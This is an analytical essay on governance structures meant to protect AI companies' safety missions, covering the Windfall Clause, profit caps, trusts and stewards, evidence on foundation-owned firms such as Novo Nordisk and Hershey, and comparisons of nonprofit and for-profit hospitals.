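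*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that an AI company sign a binding pledge, long before it has any prospect of extreme profits, to give away part of them if they ever arrive. The company's ownership and control would stay the same. The rates work like income tax bands, but the bands are based on the company's profit as a share of the world's total output. In the worked example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion, so its profit is about 1.9% of world output.

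| Profit as a share of world output | Share of this slice pledged | Slice of the $5 trillion | Amount owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24.12 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | None | $0 |

The company owes $488.12 billion, a little under a tenth of its profit. It always keeps at least half of each extra dollar, so it never has a reason to earn less.

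The pledge costs little on the day the company signs it. O'Keefe and colleagues suppose that a company in 2019 has a 1 per cent chance of reaching such profits by 2060, and that it would then pay the same sum every year for ever. Using a discount rate of about 10 per cent, they value the pledge at $649 million, about 60 per cent more than Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave in cash that year. The value depends heavily on the discount rate, and at exactly 10 per cent, with payments starting in 2060, it is nearer $1.1 billion.

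This low initial cost is also the pledge's legal defence, because courts judge a board's decision by what the directors knew when they made it. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the pledge to stock options. Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg options in 2005, the year investors valued the company at $100 million, and the options eventually yielded more than $5.3 billion. That pay looks absurd in hindsight but was reasonable when granted.

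Critics say that governments should tax windfall profits instead of relying on companies to pledge a share of them. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that a tax might be better, but a pledge needs only the company's consent, and its proceeds can go to people in other countries. They worry more about evasion, since a company about to make trillions would have a strong reason to look for loopholes. A more basic limit for a safety mission is that the windfall clause applies only after the company has made the money. Customers, investors and rivals put the same pressure on a signatory as on any other company, and the clause gives it no extra reason to test its products carefully.

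### Who may buy or convert the company

An owner who can't profit from selling a company has less reason to strip it of its mission. The United Kingdom's community interest company, a legal form that dates from 2005, limits such profit through an asset lock. The company may transfer property for less than its market value only to a charity or another asset-locked body, or for the benefit of its community. If it has shareholders, it may pay them a total of no more than 35 per cent of its distributable profits in dividends. If it closes, shareholders get back what they paid for their shares and the remainder goes to another asset-locked body. It can become a charity but not an ordinary company, and a public regulator oversees these companies.

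The asset lock removes most takeover pressure, and it removes much of the pressure from investors because it deters most of them from investing. Venture capital funds expect most of their companies to fail and rely on enormous gains from a few to cover the losses, and shares in a community interest company cannot produce such gains. The form suits organisations that can fund themselves through fees, loans and grants. A small group that audits AI models could use it, but a developer that needs billions of dollars for computing could not.

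American nonprofits have a looser version of the asset lock. They may sell what they own, but only at a fair price, and the proceeds must stay in charitable use. Delaware also bars a nonprofit from merging into a PBC, which blocks the most direct way to convert. A fair price is hard to agree on because insiders know most about what a laboratory's unfinished research is worth, and those who intend to stay on as shareholders would like the valuation to be low. Glaeser and Shleifer's warning that a nonprofit commitment is worthless if the founder can convert and keep the profits therefore applies in part even to a legal conversion.

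Locks on an organisation's shares and property don't stop its staff from leaving. Weiss describes how, from 2024, large technology companies began taking over struggling AI startups without buying them. The large company hires the startup's staff and pays to license its technology, and the fees repay the startup's investors. Microsoft reportedly did this with Inflection, Amazon with Adept and Google with Character.AI. A trust with a veto over any sale might be unable to block such a deal because the startup isn't sold, although a well-drafted veto could cover licences too.

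### What disinterested controllers can and cannot do

Weiss uses the term "aligned structuring" for any arrangement that reassigns control or profits so that a startup will put the public interest before returns. The "alignment stewards" in such an arrangement are people who have formal control but no financial stake. The stewards' first weakness is that suppliers of money, computing power and expertise have leverage over any board.

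Venture capitalists fund startups in stages, and each time a startup runs low on money they can ask for changes before investing more. If they refuse to invest more, other investors suspect that something is wrong. A famous founder can threaten to leave, which may do as much damage as a lender calling in a loan.

Weiss shows why even a perfect steward would sometimes give in to an investor. Suppose a startup can release a product now, or first add a safety feature that makes the product worth 10 units more to society. Its investor threatens to withdraw funding, which would close the company, unless it releases the product immediately.

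| Value to society without the feature | Value with it | What the steward does if left alone | What the steward does under the threat | Loss to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | −5 | Releases nothing | Releases nothing | 0 |
| −5 | 5 | Adds the feature and releases | Lets the company close | 5 |
| 5 | 15 | Adds the feature and releases | Releases without the feature | 10 |

In the bottom row, the steward gives in because an imperfect product is better for society than none. Weiss concludes that only a "fundamentalist", who would let the company die rather than compromise, can resist such pressure, and that society would be worse off with fundamentalists in charge.

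The table holds only if the investor is willing to carry out the threat. An investor who closes the company loses everything already invested, usually over a delay that might have cost much less. If the steward is known to refuse such demands, the investor may never make them. The threat is more believable from a large investor with many other companies, or from a cloud provider that could sell the same computing power to a competitor. A steward's reputation for refusing therefore has some value that the table leaves out, especially when the investor has the most to lose.

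Weiss's other objection is that stewards may know too little. Companies make harmful products because managers profit from them or because managers misjudge the danger. Replacing managers who own shares with stewards who don't can address only the profit motive, and may make misjudgements more likely, because the founders have worked on the technology for years while a director learns about it from papers and meetings. This gap in knowledge is widest early on, when the product exists only as ideas and unfinished code.

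How much a steward's technical skill matters depends on the product. Weiss compares an AI system that chooses targets for nuclear missiles with one that chooses music. Anyone can see why losing control of the missile system would be disastrous, but judging how likely that is takes technical skill. The music system is easy to understand, and the hard part is working out whether it will narrow people's tastes and weaken cultural diversity. A steward with a background in public policy is therefore much more useful for overseeing the music system. Advanced AI models resemble the missile system in this respect, which is a problem for boards of distinguished outsiders who lack technical skill.

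Stewards can ask the founders for advice, but they won't trust all of it equally. A steward has no reason to doubt a founder who stands to get rich from a product and warns that it is dangerous, but if the same founder says it is safe, the steward may suspect self-interest and block it anyway. Stewards will therefore tend to err by blocking safe products. Weiss counts this as a loss to society, and for music software it is. Where approving a dangerous product would be catastrophic, though, the founders may have wanted a board that leans this way. Stewards can also hire their own technical staff to learn more about the products, though the company would still know more than they do.

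### Caps and investors who profit in other ways

A profit cap is meant to make investors less eager to trade safety for money, but Weiss doubts that it affects the investors who matter most. By one count, deals that included corporate investors supplied 89.7 per cent of the money that went into generative AI startups worldwide in 2023. In another survey, only 11 per cent of 79 corporate venture capital units put financial returns ahead of strategic aims such as early access to technology or new demand for the parent company's products. A cap on a cloud company's shares in a startup doesn't limit what the company earns by selling the startup computing power. The company can also press for faster releases so that it can use the technology in its own products.

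Capping investors' returns can give them a reason to oppose safety measures. In Weiss's example, two investors each own half of a company worth $100 million, and one of them can receive no more than $50 million. A new safety feature has an even chance of raising the company's value to $120 million, because it prevents lawsuits, or lowering it to $90 million, because it costs more than it saves. The company's expected gain is $5 million. The uncapped investor expects half of that and votes in favour. The capped investor would gain nothing from the good outcome and lose $5 million in the bad one, so they vote against the feature unless conscience outweighs the expected loss of $2.5 million. A cap of $500 million would make no difference to either investor's vote. With a cap of $5 million, the capped investor would receive the same amount either way, so even a little concern for the public would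 decide their vote.

The result in this example depends on the safety feature being a gamble. It reverses when safety work makes a company's future more predictable, as much of it does. Suppose that without extra testing the company is equally likely to be worth $120 million or $80 million, and that with testing it will certainly be worth $98 million. An uncapped investor with a half share expects $50 million without the tests and $49 million with them, and so votes against testing. If the same share is capped at $50 million, the investor gets either $50 million or $40 million without the tests, an average of $45 million, and so votes for testing to get $49 million. In general, capped investors dislike uncertainty. This helps safety if haste is a bigger gamble for the company than caution, which is probably the case for a developer that could face an accident.

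### Who can afford such a structure

Weiss also thinks that founders overrate new legal forms. Venture capitalists who sue founders risk losing future deals, so lawsuits over a cautious release are unlikely even in an ordinary company. Founders can get investors to promise not to sue, within limits that courts set. Unusual structures have drawbacks. Investors who give up control want a lower share price in return, founders may work less hard if outsiders can dismiss them, and an unfamiliar form may put off an investor who is looking at dozens of startups.

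Startups with famous founders can get investors to accept these costs. Anthropic raised $124 million in its first major round in 2021, when the median for such rounds was $11 million. But a company's bargaining power falls as it needs more money, and Weiss cites investors' growing objections to OpenAI's structure as an example. So the companies that train the most powerful models may find it hardest to keep a protective structure, even though they start with the best chance of getting one.

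Weiss's conclusion is about whether governments should encourage all AI startups to adopt such structures, and it rests on theory because two companies are too few to test it. It counts less against a particular structure at a particular company. Weiss expects stewards to do better where the company does not depend on a few investors or suppliers, where the technology is mature or easy for outsiders to understand, and where the stewards are unusually able. Caps should work better on investors who only want financial returns. In a shorter piece for ECGI, a research network on corporate governance, Weiss suggests that the structures might work best as publicity. A company could use them that way, but they would still put some pressure on it if employees had joined because of them and would leave if the company dropped them.

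### Rival proposals, and who loses money

In 2025 AI researchers and legal experts, including three Nobel laureates, took the opposite view in *Not for Private Gain*, an open letter about OpenAI's plans to restructure. They wanted its nonprofit to keep full control over the business, including the power to dismiss executives. They also wanted a majority of independent directors and continued oversight by attorneys general. They considered a public benefit corporation's duty to its stated benefit ineffective. Weiss replies that they overemphasise formal control, though without it a steward has nothing to bargain with.

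Weiss's own alternative is to keep the company an ordinary corporation and protect the mission by contract. Since 2024 Delaware has expressly allowed a company to agree with its shareholders that it will not take specified actions without somebody's consent. A safety body could use such an agreement to hold a veto over, say, the release of a new model. Other shareholders might argue that the directors breached their duty by agreeing to it, but Weiss expects that argument to fail. The company keeps its usual investors and remains under the same market pressures, except on decisions the veto covers.

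Weiss also imagines professional stewards who would each serve many startups, which would be cheaper than a trust for each startup. These stewards would at least have income at risk, since a bad one could lose clients. But their clients would be the companies they supervise, which might prefer a lenient steward to a good one. Auditors and credit rating agencies have had the same problem for decades.

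A useful test of each of these designs is who loses money if the company performs poorly, and whether they can do anything about it.

| Design | Who loses money if performance is poor | Can they replace the managers? |
|---|---|---|
| PBC | Shareholders | Yes, by electing new directors |
| Extra votes for founders | Founders and other shareholders | Only the founders can |
| Golden share or contractual veto | Shareholders, but not the holder of the veto | Yes, though they may need consent to sell the company |
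| Trust that elects most of the board | Shareholders, but not the trustees | No, unless they can override the trust |
| Nonprofit parent | Outside investors, and the parent's charitable budget | Only the parent can, and its directors lose nothing personally |
| Board elected by the public | Investors, and customers if prices rise | Customers can if they have votes |
| Profit cap | Investors while the company is worth less than the cap, and the mission above it | Depends on who holds the votes |
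| Windfall Clause | Shareholders | Yes |
| Community interest company | Lenders, and shareholders up to what they put in | Shareholders can, but have little to gain from it |

The designs that best protect a mission are mostly those in which the people who lose money can't replace the managers. Investors in such a company can still refuse to fund the next round. Weiss treats that refusal as a threat to the mission, because an investor can use it to force an unsafe release. It is also the main remaining penalty for a company that wastes its resources, and a founder cannot easily remove the threat without also removing the penalty. A company that raises several years' money in advance will be freer to delay a dangerous product, but during those years nobody will be able to punish its managers for doing their jobs badly.

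## How do companies owned by foundations perform?

Foundations own some of the largest companies in northern Europe. Economists have compared these companies with ordinary firms since the 1990s, mostly in Denmark, and found that on average they earn about as much as their competitors. Agency-cost theory, however, predicts that they will be wasteful, because no investor can replace the foundation's board and its members lose no money when the company does badly. Performance varies widely between foundations, and the differences may depend on how the founder set up the board.

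### How foundation ownership works

A company's founder, usually late in life, gives a controlling block of shares to a new nonprofit foundation instead of leaving it to heirs or selling it. Danish law makes the gift irrevocable. The founder writes a charter and picks the first board, which usually chooses its own successors, though some charters give that choice to an outsider. For example, the Royal Danish Academy of Sciences appoints the whole board of the Carlsberg Foundation, which has controlled the brewer since 1882.

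The company stays an ordinary business with its own board and managers. It competes for customers, borrows from banks and often lists some of its shares. The Novo Nordisk Foundation holds about 28 per cent of the shares in Novo Nordisk, the drug company that makes Ozempic and Wegovy, but has about 77 per cent of the votes because its shares carry extra voting rights. Customers, lenders and competing employers put the same pressure on Novo as on any drug company. Outside shareholders can sell, but they can't outvote the foundation, and nobody can buy the company without the foundation's consent.

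Foundation directors have little money at stake. Hansmann and Thomsen (2018), in *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms*, put their average fee at $13,593 a year, about a third of what directors of listed Danish companies received. A tenth of the foundation directors were unpaid, and none received shares or bonuses. Their average age was 64, so probably few were trying to impress a future employer. A government regulator checks that they obey the law and the foundation's charter, but it can't dismiss them for low profits.

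Most foundations' charters put the company ahead of charitable giving. For example, the board of the Hempel Foundation, which owns a paint maker, must secure the company's continuation and development before it gives profits to good causes.

*Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (Thomsen, 2018) estimates that foundation-owned companies provide 5 per cent of jobs in Denmark, 10 per cent of the value its businesses add, half of its research and development, and 70 per cent of the value of its stock market. The last two figures are so high because foundations controlled the country's three largest companies at the time, Novo Nordisk, the shipping group Maersk and Carlsberg. Bosch in Germany and Tata in India have similar owners.

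### Profits, growth and survival

Hansmann and Thomsen collected three Danish comparisons of return on equity, which is a company's profit as a percentage of the money that belongs to its shareholders. None shows a statistically significant difference between foundation-owned companies and others.

| Period | Companies with scattered shareholders | Family-owned companies | Foundation-owned companies |
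|---|---|---|---|
| 1982–1992 | 10.9% | 11.3% | 11.4% |
| 1995–2002 | 9.1% | 12.4% | 14.5% |
| 2003–2008 | 12.7% (all listed companies) | | 11.1% |

These figures may overstate how well foundation-owned companies perform. Foreign companies often buy the most profitable ordinary firms, which then leave the Danish stock exchange and drop out of the comparison, whereas foundations usually refuse to sell. A shortage of capital can also raise the average return. Suppose two companies each have two possible projects costing $100 million each, one returning 20 per cent a year and the other 10 per cent, and that capital costs 7 per cent. A foundation-owned company that can afford only the better project reports a return of 20 per cent. Its rival does both and reports 15 per cent, but it makes $30 million rather than $20 million, and still earns more after paying for the extra capital.

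A study of all Danish foundation-owned companies from 2000 to 2012, summarised by Thomsen, found that they had lower returns on assets than other companies overall. The large ones did better than other large firms, but the small ones did worse than other small firms. Foundation-owned companies' sales also grew more slowly, by 4.8 per cent a year against 6.7 per cent for other companies. Over twelve years at those rates, their sales would rise by about 75 per cent, while other companies' sales would more than double.

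German foundation-owned companies had significantly lower returns on equity than firms of similar size in the same industry, partly because they employed more people and borrowed less. Investors also seem to prefer other owners. Share prices of listed German firms rose when foundations reduced their stakes, but did not fall significantly when foundations increased them.

The newest and most favourable evidence comes from *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Schröder and Thomsen, 2025), which matched 97 listed foundation-owned firms from around the world with family-owned and investor-owned firms of similar size in the same industries, using data from 2001 to 2020. The foundation-owned firms had an average return on assets of 12.1 per cent, against 10.0 per cent for the others. Investors also valued them more highly relative to their assets. Other shareholders seemed to approve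 of their acquisitions. The foundation-owned firms' share prices rose by 1.2 per cent relative to the market in the week around an announcement, against 0.93 per cent for the other firms.

Schröder and Thomsen do not claim that foundation ownership caused these results, because founders choose carefully which companies to put in a foundation. Several foundations that own companies, including Carlsberg's and Novo Nordisk's, helped fund the research. An earlier Danish study avoided part of the selection problem by following companies that switched to foundation ownership and comparing them with similar companies that did not. The performance of the companies that switched did not change significantly.

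Foundation-owned companies are more cautious and last longer. Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners*, compared 394 of them with about 50,000 other Danish firms. The foundation-owned companies financed 52 per cent of their assets with equity, against 42 per cent for the others, so they depended less on lenders. Their managers were also less likely to leave. An estimated 30 per cent of foundation-owned companies survive past 40 years, compared with 10 per cent of the others.

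Much of the gap in survival arises because a founder typically sets up the foundation some 30 years after starting the company, so companies that failed young never had the chance to become foundation-owned. Even among companies that reached the age of 30, 80 per cent of the ordinary ones had closed or merged into another company by 60, against 30 per cent of the foundation-owned ones. But as with nonprofit hospitals, survival alone is weak evidence of efficiency, because a foundation that refuses to sell will keep a company alive whether or not it would do better under another owner.

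### Boards that act like owners

Hansmann and Thomsen studied why some foundations do much better than others. For about five years between 2003 and 2008, they followed 110 Danish companies in which a foundation held more than half the votes. They scored each foundation on a governance index, with one point for each of six features. The table shows the companies' average return on assets, which is profit before interest and tax as a percentage of everything the company owns.

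| The foundation scores a point if | Return with the feature | Return without it |
|---|---|---|
| No more than two of its directors also sit on the company's board | 6.4% | 3.8% |
| The company has outside shareholders, and its shares are not listed | 5.3% | 4.9% |
| The company's shares trade on the stock exchange | 10.6% | 4.2% |
| It owns more than one company | 7.4% | 4.1% |
| Its office is at a different address from the company's | 7.3% | 4.2% |
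| Its charter includes a general charitable purpose | 5.4% | 4.0% |

The highest possible score is five, because a company can't be both listed and unlisted. Companies whose foundations scored zero earned 3.3 per cent on their assets, compared with 12.6 per cent for those whose foundations scored five. But most foundations scored two or less, and their companies earned only about 3 to 4 per cent.

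High scorers tend to be larger, and large companies earn more regardless of score. After allowing for size, age, industry and year, Hansmann and Thomsen found that each extra point on the index was associated with a return on assets 1.1 percentage points higher. A typical difference between two foundations is 1.2 points, which corresponds to about 1.3 percentage points of return. The average company earned 5 per cent, so this is about a quarter more profit.

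The features matter more together than separately. When Hansmann and Thomsen tested all six at once, only private outside shareholders had a detectable effect, and it was weak. More separation is not always better. Companies did best, earning 9.4 per cent, when some, but no more than a quarter, of the foundation's directors (usually one or two people) had a role at the company. They earned 3.5 per cent with no overlap and 4.0 per cent with complete overlap. Presumably a foundation board with no link to the company doesn't know enough about it, and one made up of the company's own directors is checking its own work.

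Hansmann and Thomsen tested whether high profits lead to high scores, since profitable companies might find it easier to list their shares, buy other firms and rent a second office. They reconstructed the index for 1998 for 84 of the companies. Companies with high scores in 1998 tended to have higher profits in 2003–2008, but those with high profits in 1998 tended to have lower scores later. This suggests that governance affects profit. However, 1998 profits did not predict later profits, so a single year's figure may be too erratic to reveal much.

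They also looked at how a better structure could raise profits. About 6.5 per cent of the companies changed their chief executive each year. The odds of a change were about 1.6 times as high for each extra point on the index, and the link was stronger when profits were low. Boards that keep their distance from managers may find it easier to replace them.

Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that directors in this position become "virtual owners". A director who rarely meets the managers, sees a share price every day and can compare two companies will see the business much as its founder would. Foundation directors often described their job in terms of the founder's wishes, and may think of themselves as the founder's heirs. A simpler explanation is that distance makes it harder for managers to win the board over. Hansmann and Thomsen could not distinguish between the two explanations, but they prefer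 virtual ownership because it would also explain why foundation-owned companies generally do well.

The poor record of the Danish savings associations that became foundation-owned banks gives some support to both. These banks had no admired founder, and the law required most of a bank foundation's directors to sit on the bank's board. Several of the banks failed after taking too much risk before the 2008 financial crisis, and parliament removed the requirement in 2011.

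The study compares foundations only with one another, so it can't show that any of them outperforms an investor as an owner. Foundations rarely change their structure, so almost all the evidence comes from differences between companies. An unmeasured strength, such as a gifted founder, could therefore explain both the profits and the structure. The effect disappeared in an analysis of changes within the same company, but there were too few changes to make this a good test.

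Two later studies also conflict with parts of it. Schröder and Thomsen found that unlisted foundation-owned firms earned more than listed ones, while *Performance of foundation-owned firms in Germany*, by Block, Jarchow and colleagues, found no difference between listed and unlisted ones. In Germany, companies owned by foundations that support the founder's family did better than those owned by charitable foundations, but Schröder and Thomsen's international sample suggests the opposite.

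The index measures success by profit. A board that acts like a virtual owner keeps much of the discipline that investors would provide, which is good for efficiency. But this doesn't show that the board would give up profit for a mission. Hansmann and Thomsen expected charitable foundations to push harder for profit, because they have a use for the money.

The nearest thing to evidence about a wider mission is companies' environmental, social and governance ratings. According to IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success*, foundation-owned firms in 28 countries scored 7.7 to 8.3 percentage points higher than other firms. These ratings reward good policies and disclosure, and a company can earn a high one without turning down a profitable product.

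### Scarce capital and captured boards

A foundation that wants to keep control has to limit how many voting shares its company sells. Danish companies used to get around this by selling investors shares with few votes, but Thomsen reports that large investors have refused to buy new issues of such shares in recent decades. Foundations also avoid heavy borrowing. That leaves profits as the main source of money for growth, which probably explains much of the slower growth in the Danish figures.

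The board may also end up serving somebody other than the founder. Dutch companies have used foundations to defend against takeovers, with managers influencing the foundation that is supposed to oversee them. One such foundation held 63 per cent of the votes in the supermarket group Ahold when an accounting scandal broke. In Italy, a 1990 law gave the shares of public savings banks to charitable foundations, and local politicians came to dominate the foundations' boards. Banks under these foundations had more bad loans and less capital than other banks.

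In Denmark, foundations where outsiders appoint directors did no better than those where the board chooses its own members, and if anything slightly worse.

### American limits and the Hershey sale

Foundation-owned companies were common in the United States until 1969. Congress feared that foundations would neglect charity for business and compete unfairly with firms that paid tax. It therefore barred a private foundation and people connected with it from together holding more than 20 per cent of a company's voting shares, or 35 per cent if somebody else has control. A foundation over the limit owes a tax of 10 per cent of the value of the excess shares, and a further 200 per cent if it still doesn't sell them.

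The limits apply to private foundations, which are typically funded by one family or company, not to public charities such as hospitals. In 2018 Congress added an exception that suited Newman's Own, the food company that the actor Paul Newman left to his foundation. A private foundation may now own a whole company if it did not buy the shares, the founder's family does not run the business, and the company pays its profits to charity every year. The last condition makes the exception unsuitable for a company that needs to reinvest its profits to grow.

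Hershey, the chocolate maker, is the best-known American survivor. A trust that supports a school for poor children holds most of the votes. In July 2002 its trustees announced that they might sell the company to diversify the trust's investments, and the share price rose from $62.50 to $78.30. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, went to court to protect the town of Hershey from the effects of a sale. A judge temporarily blocked a sale, the trustees dropped the plan in September, and the share price fell to $65.

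The legal scholars Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff estimated in 2008 that blocking the sale had cost shareholders about $2.7 billion, including some $850 million that belonged to the trust. They took the jump in the share price as a measure of how much value the trust's control was wasting. Hansmann and Thomsen reply that this is one event at one company, and that Hershey's shares did much better than the market over the surrounding four years and over the longer term.

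Both claims can be true, because a company can do well and still be worth more to a buyer, who might close overlapping factories or raise prices. Buyers also pay extra for control itself. The case is worrying because the official who was supposed to protect the charity blocked a sale that would have made it richer. He was defending the interests of local people, who, unlike the schoolchildren, could vote for him.

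### Novo Nordisk replaces its board

Novo Nordisk was for years the strongest example in favour of foundation ownership. By 2025 it had lost ground to its rival Eli Lilly in weight-loss drugs, and it replaced its chief executive after its share price slumped. It also cut its profit growth forecast three times that year and announced 9,000 layoffs, more than a tenth of its staff, according to The Sun Malaysia's *Novo Nordisk to replace majority of board amid governance shake-up*.

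In October Novo Nordisk (2025) announced that its directors and the foundation disagreed about who should sit on its board. The directors wanted to add a few people with new skills, and the foundation wanted a more extensive change. Since the foundation had most of the votes, the chair, Helge Lund, and six other directors decided not to stand again. Only the head of the foundation's investment company and four directors elected by employees stayed. In November shareholders elected Lars Rebien Sørensen, the foundation's chair and a former chief executive of Novo, to lead the new board. One observer told Fortune (2025) that they could not recall so large a change at once in nearly 20 years.

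A foundation can therefore punish poor performance as harshly as any investor, and this one did so in less than a month. But it acted after the share price had already fallen, a warning it would not have had if the company were unlisted. The change, which other shareholders could not block, also brought the two boards closer together. When the same person chairs both, the foundation has to judge the work of its own chair, and the index suggests that a company does better when most of the foundation's directors have no role in it.

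### Mozilla and Patagonia

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox web browser, is a closer comparison for AI companies than breweries are. The nonprofit Mozilla Foundation has owned all of the Mozilla Corporation since 2005, so no investor can force it to drop its aim of keeping the internet open. But Firefox is free and earns most of its income from search engines that pay to be its default. In 2025 Mozilla's chief financial officer testified that Firefox brought in about 90 per cent of the company's revenue, and that about 85 per cent of that came from Google, which makes the rival browser Chrome.

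He was testifying in the American government's case against Google, in which a judge had already found that Google used such deals to protect an illegal monopoly. He argued against banning the payments because Firefox might not survive without them. Mozilla, which exists partly to stop any one company from dominating the web, was therefore defending payments from the dominant company. Foundation ownership does not protect a company from a customer it can't replace.

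In 2022 the Chouinard family gave away its company, Patagonia. The voting stock, 2 per cent of the shares, went to a trust that the family and its advisers oversee. The other 98 per cent went to the Holdfast Collective, a nonprofit that campaigns on the environment. Each year Holdfast gets whatever profit the company does not reinvest, which the family expected to be about $100 million. Holdfast is not a private foundation, so the 1969 limits don't apply to it.

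The foundations behind Bosch and Mahle in Germany similarly hold nearly all the claims on profit but no votes. This keeps those who spend the money from pressing the company to earn more, but it also means that Holdfast can do nothing if the trustees run the business badly. Patagonia is privately held and made the change only recently, so outsiders have little evidence of how well it works.

### Why a young AI company is different

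Nearly all the companies in these studies were mature and profitable before a foundation took control. Hansmann and Thomsen write that entrepreneurs presumably do not want "perpetual monuments to their failures". Thomsen and colleagues think foundation ownership suits companies with enough equity and cash flow to pay for much of their own growth. Patagonia was already about fifty years old when its owners gave it away.

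OpenAI's nonprofit, by contrast, controlled the business from the start, when it had almost no revenue. A developer that needs billions of dollars before it makes a profit can't finance itself from earnings, as the Danish companies do, and it would fall behind if it accepted slower growth. The weaker results for small firms are therefore a better guide to such a developer's prospects than the figures for Novo or Carlsberg. The length of foundation ownership may also matter. Schröder and Thomsen found a clear advantage in return on assets among companies that had been under a foundation for more than 45 years, and no significant one among the rest.

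The missions also differ. Carlsberg's foundation rarely has to choose between profit and funding science, because selling more beer pays for more science. The directors of an AI developer with a safety mission might have to hold back the product that funds the rest of its work, and no study of foundation-owned companies has tested whether a board would do that.

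## What happens when nonprofits compete with for-profit firms?

Hospitals allow a closer test of whether an organisation without owners will give up profit for its mission, because some medical services reliably lose money and hospitals can usually choose whether to provide them. Economists have compared nonprofit, for-profit and government hospitals for decades, since all three operate in the same American cities, treat the same illnesses and bill the same insurers.

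### Why the comparison is hard

A for-profit hospital may have low costs because it is well run or because its patients cost less to treat. For-profit owners can choose where to build, and Horwitz (2005), in *Does Corporate Ownership Matter?*, cites research suggesting that they favour sites near hospitals of last resort, which take the patients who can't pay.

Nonprofits have some advantages over for-profit firms. They are exempt from most taxes and can borrow cheaply because their lenders often pay no tax on the interest. Brookings estimates that the tax subsidy to nonprofit hospitals was about $37 billion in 2021. Politicians of both parties now ask what the public gets in return. In April 2026 the chairman of the House committee that writes American tax law said that large nonprofit hospital systems look "like hedge funds with hospital beds".

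Studying hospitals that change ownership form doesn't solve the problem. Few hospitals switch, and Horwitz points out that those losing money are the most likely both to switch and to stop investing in services.

Neighbouring hospitals also affect each other. If a for-profit rival pushes a nonprofit into copying it, the two will look alike, and an economist who compares them may wrongly conclude that ownership makes no difference. The better studies therefore use a rule change that affected many hospitals at once, or compare nonprofits with many for-profit neighbours to those with few.

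### A windfall for treating the poor

In 1990 California began paying hospitals extra for treating poor patients. At the time Medicaid, the public insurance scheme for people on low incomes, covered only about 80 per cent of what its patients cost, and uninsured patients were even less profitable. Under the new programme, hospitals where these two groups accounted for at least 25 per cent of costs received between $240 and $1,052 for each day a Medicaid patient stayed. A typical hospital just below 25 per cent could gain $3 million by admitting a few more poor patients.

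Duggan (2000), in *Hospital Ownership and Public Medical Spending*, followed 397 California hospitals from 1987 to 1995. Nonprofit hospitals pursued a subsidy for treating Medicaid patients as eagerly as for-profit hospitals did, which is evidence against the idea that the ban on paying out profits makes nonprofit managers less interested in money. Both kinds of private hospital drew Medicaid patients away from government hospitals, whose share of these patients fell from more than 42 per cent to 29 per cent in five years. The government hospitals' share of uninsured patients, who brought no extra payment, rose from 38 to 48 per cent.

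Duggan also found that for every $100 of subsidy, nonprofits' net worth rose by $85 and for-profits' by $100, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the money went into financial assets rather than buildings, equipment or better care for the poor. Government hospitals gained nothing, because local governments cut their own support by about the same amount as the subsidy. Infant mortality did not improve faster in the areas where many Medicaid patients had moved to private hospitals.

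These results fit poorly with Glaeser and Shleifer's model, in which a nonprofit that receives a gift spends part of it on quality. Duggan concludes that the people who run nonprofit hospitals are no more altruistic than those who run for-profit ones. This goes slightly beyond the evidence, because a hospital that saves a windfall may be preparing for the subsidy to end, and a few years of accounts can't show whether it saved out of prudence or indifference. Still, the results don't support donors' assumption that a mission-led organisation will spend any spare cash on its mission.

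### Does competition make nonprofits more efficient?

Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan studied elderly Americans who had suffered heart attacks. In areas with for-profit hospitals, spending on these patients' hospital care was about 2.4 per cent lower than elsewhere, and their health outcomes were about the same. In an article for the Hoover Institution, they argue that the for-profits' own patients cannot account for the whole saving. If for-profits treated a tenth of an area's patients, those patients would have to cost 24 per cent less than everyone else's to bring the area's average down by 2.4 per cent. More likely, the other hospitals reduced their spending too.

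Kessler and McClellan are cautious about generalising their findings. They studied one illness in one group of patients and measured health by deaths and readmissions, which may miss some of the harm from cost-cutting.

Competition can also improve hospitals when none of them has shareholders. Bloom, Propper and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Competition on Management Quality*, studied public hospitals in England, where central government decides which hospitals open and close. Ministers might close poorly managed hospitals, so simply comparing areas with many hospitals and areas with few would mislead. The researchers therefore used the fact that governments avoid closing hospitals where they expect a tight election, which leaves those areas with more hospitals for reasons unrelated to how well they are run.

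"The Impact of Competition on Management Quality: Evidence from Public Hospitals" found that one additional rival raised a hospital's management score by 0.4 standard deviations, enough to move an average hospital above about two-thirds of the others if the scores follow a bell curve. Survival after emergency heart attacks rose by 9.7 per cent. This is good evidence that rivals can provide some of the pressure to manage well that owners would otherwise provide. But the hospitals all had the same kind of owner, so it doesn't show how a for-profit rival would change them.

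American nonprofit hospitals seem to have weaker oversight than for-profit ones, judging by their boards. Lewellen and colleagues found that large nonprofit hospital systems have 19.8 directors on average, against 9.0 at comparable for-profit systems. Only 39 per cent of the nonprofits' outside directors had worked in health care, against 61 per cent of the for-profits'. A typical outside director of a for-profit system earns about $270,000 a year and owns $594,000 of its shares, while most outside directors of nonprofit systems are unpaid. Chief executives' pay at nonprofit hospitals rises with profit but not with the quality of care or the amount of charity.

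Even so, nonprofit hospitals average 0.08 on an index that combines deaths, readmissions and patients' opinions, while for-profits average −0.29 and the average hospital scores about zero. Lewellen and colleagues used death and readmission rates adjusted for how sick the patients were, but the averages are not adjusted for the hospitals' locations. Weak boards have evidently not ruined nonprofit hospitals, and competition for patients may be part of the reason.

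### Does competition make them behave like for-profits?

Horwitz thought that economists had found few differences between types of hospital because they mostly looked at finances. All hospitals face the same billing rules, and the law limits when they can turn patients away. Managers have more freedom to choose which services to open or close. Horwitz therefore examined more than thirty services at urban hospitals from 1988 to 2000 and sorted them by profitability. She then estimated how likely each type of hospital was to offer them, adjusting for size, region, teaching role and local population.

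| Likelihood of offering the service | For-profit | Nonprofit | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-heart surgery (profitable) | 40.9% | 33.6% | 27.9% |
| Psychiatric emergency care (unprofitable) | 41% | 48% | 56% |
| Home health care, 1988 | 17.5% | 40.9% | 38.1% |
| Home health care, 1996, at the height of its profitability | 60.9% | 51.7% | 51.9% |
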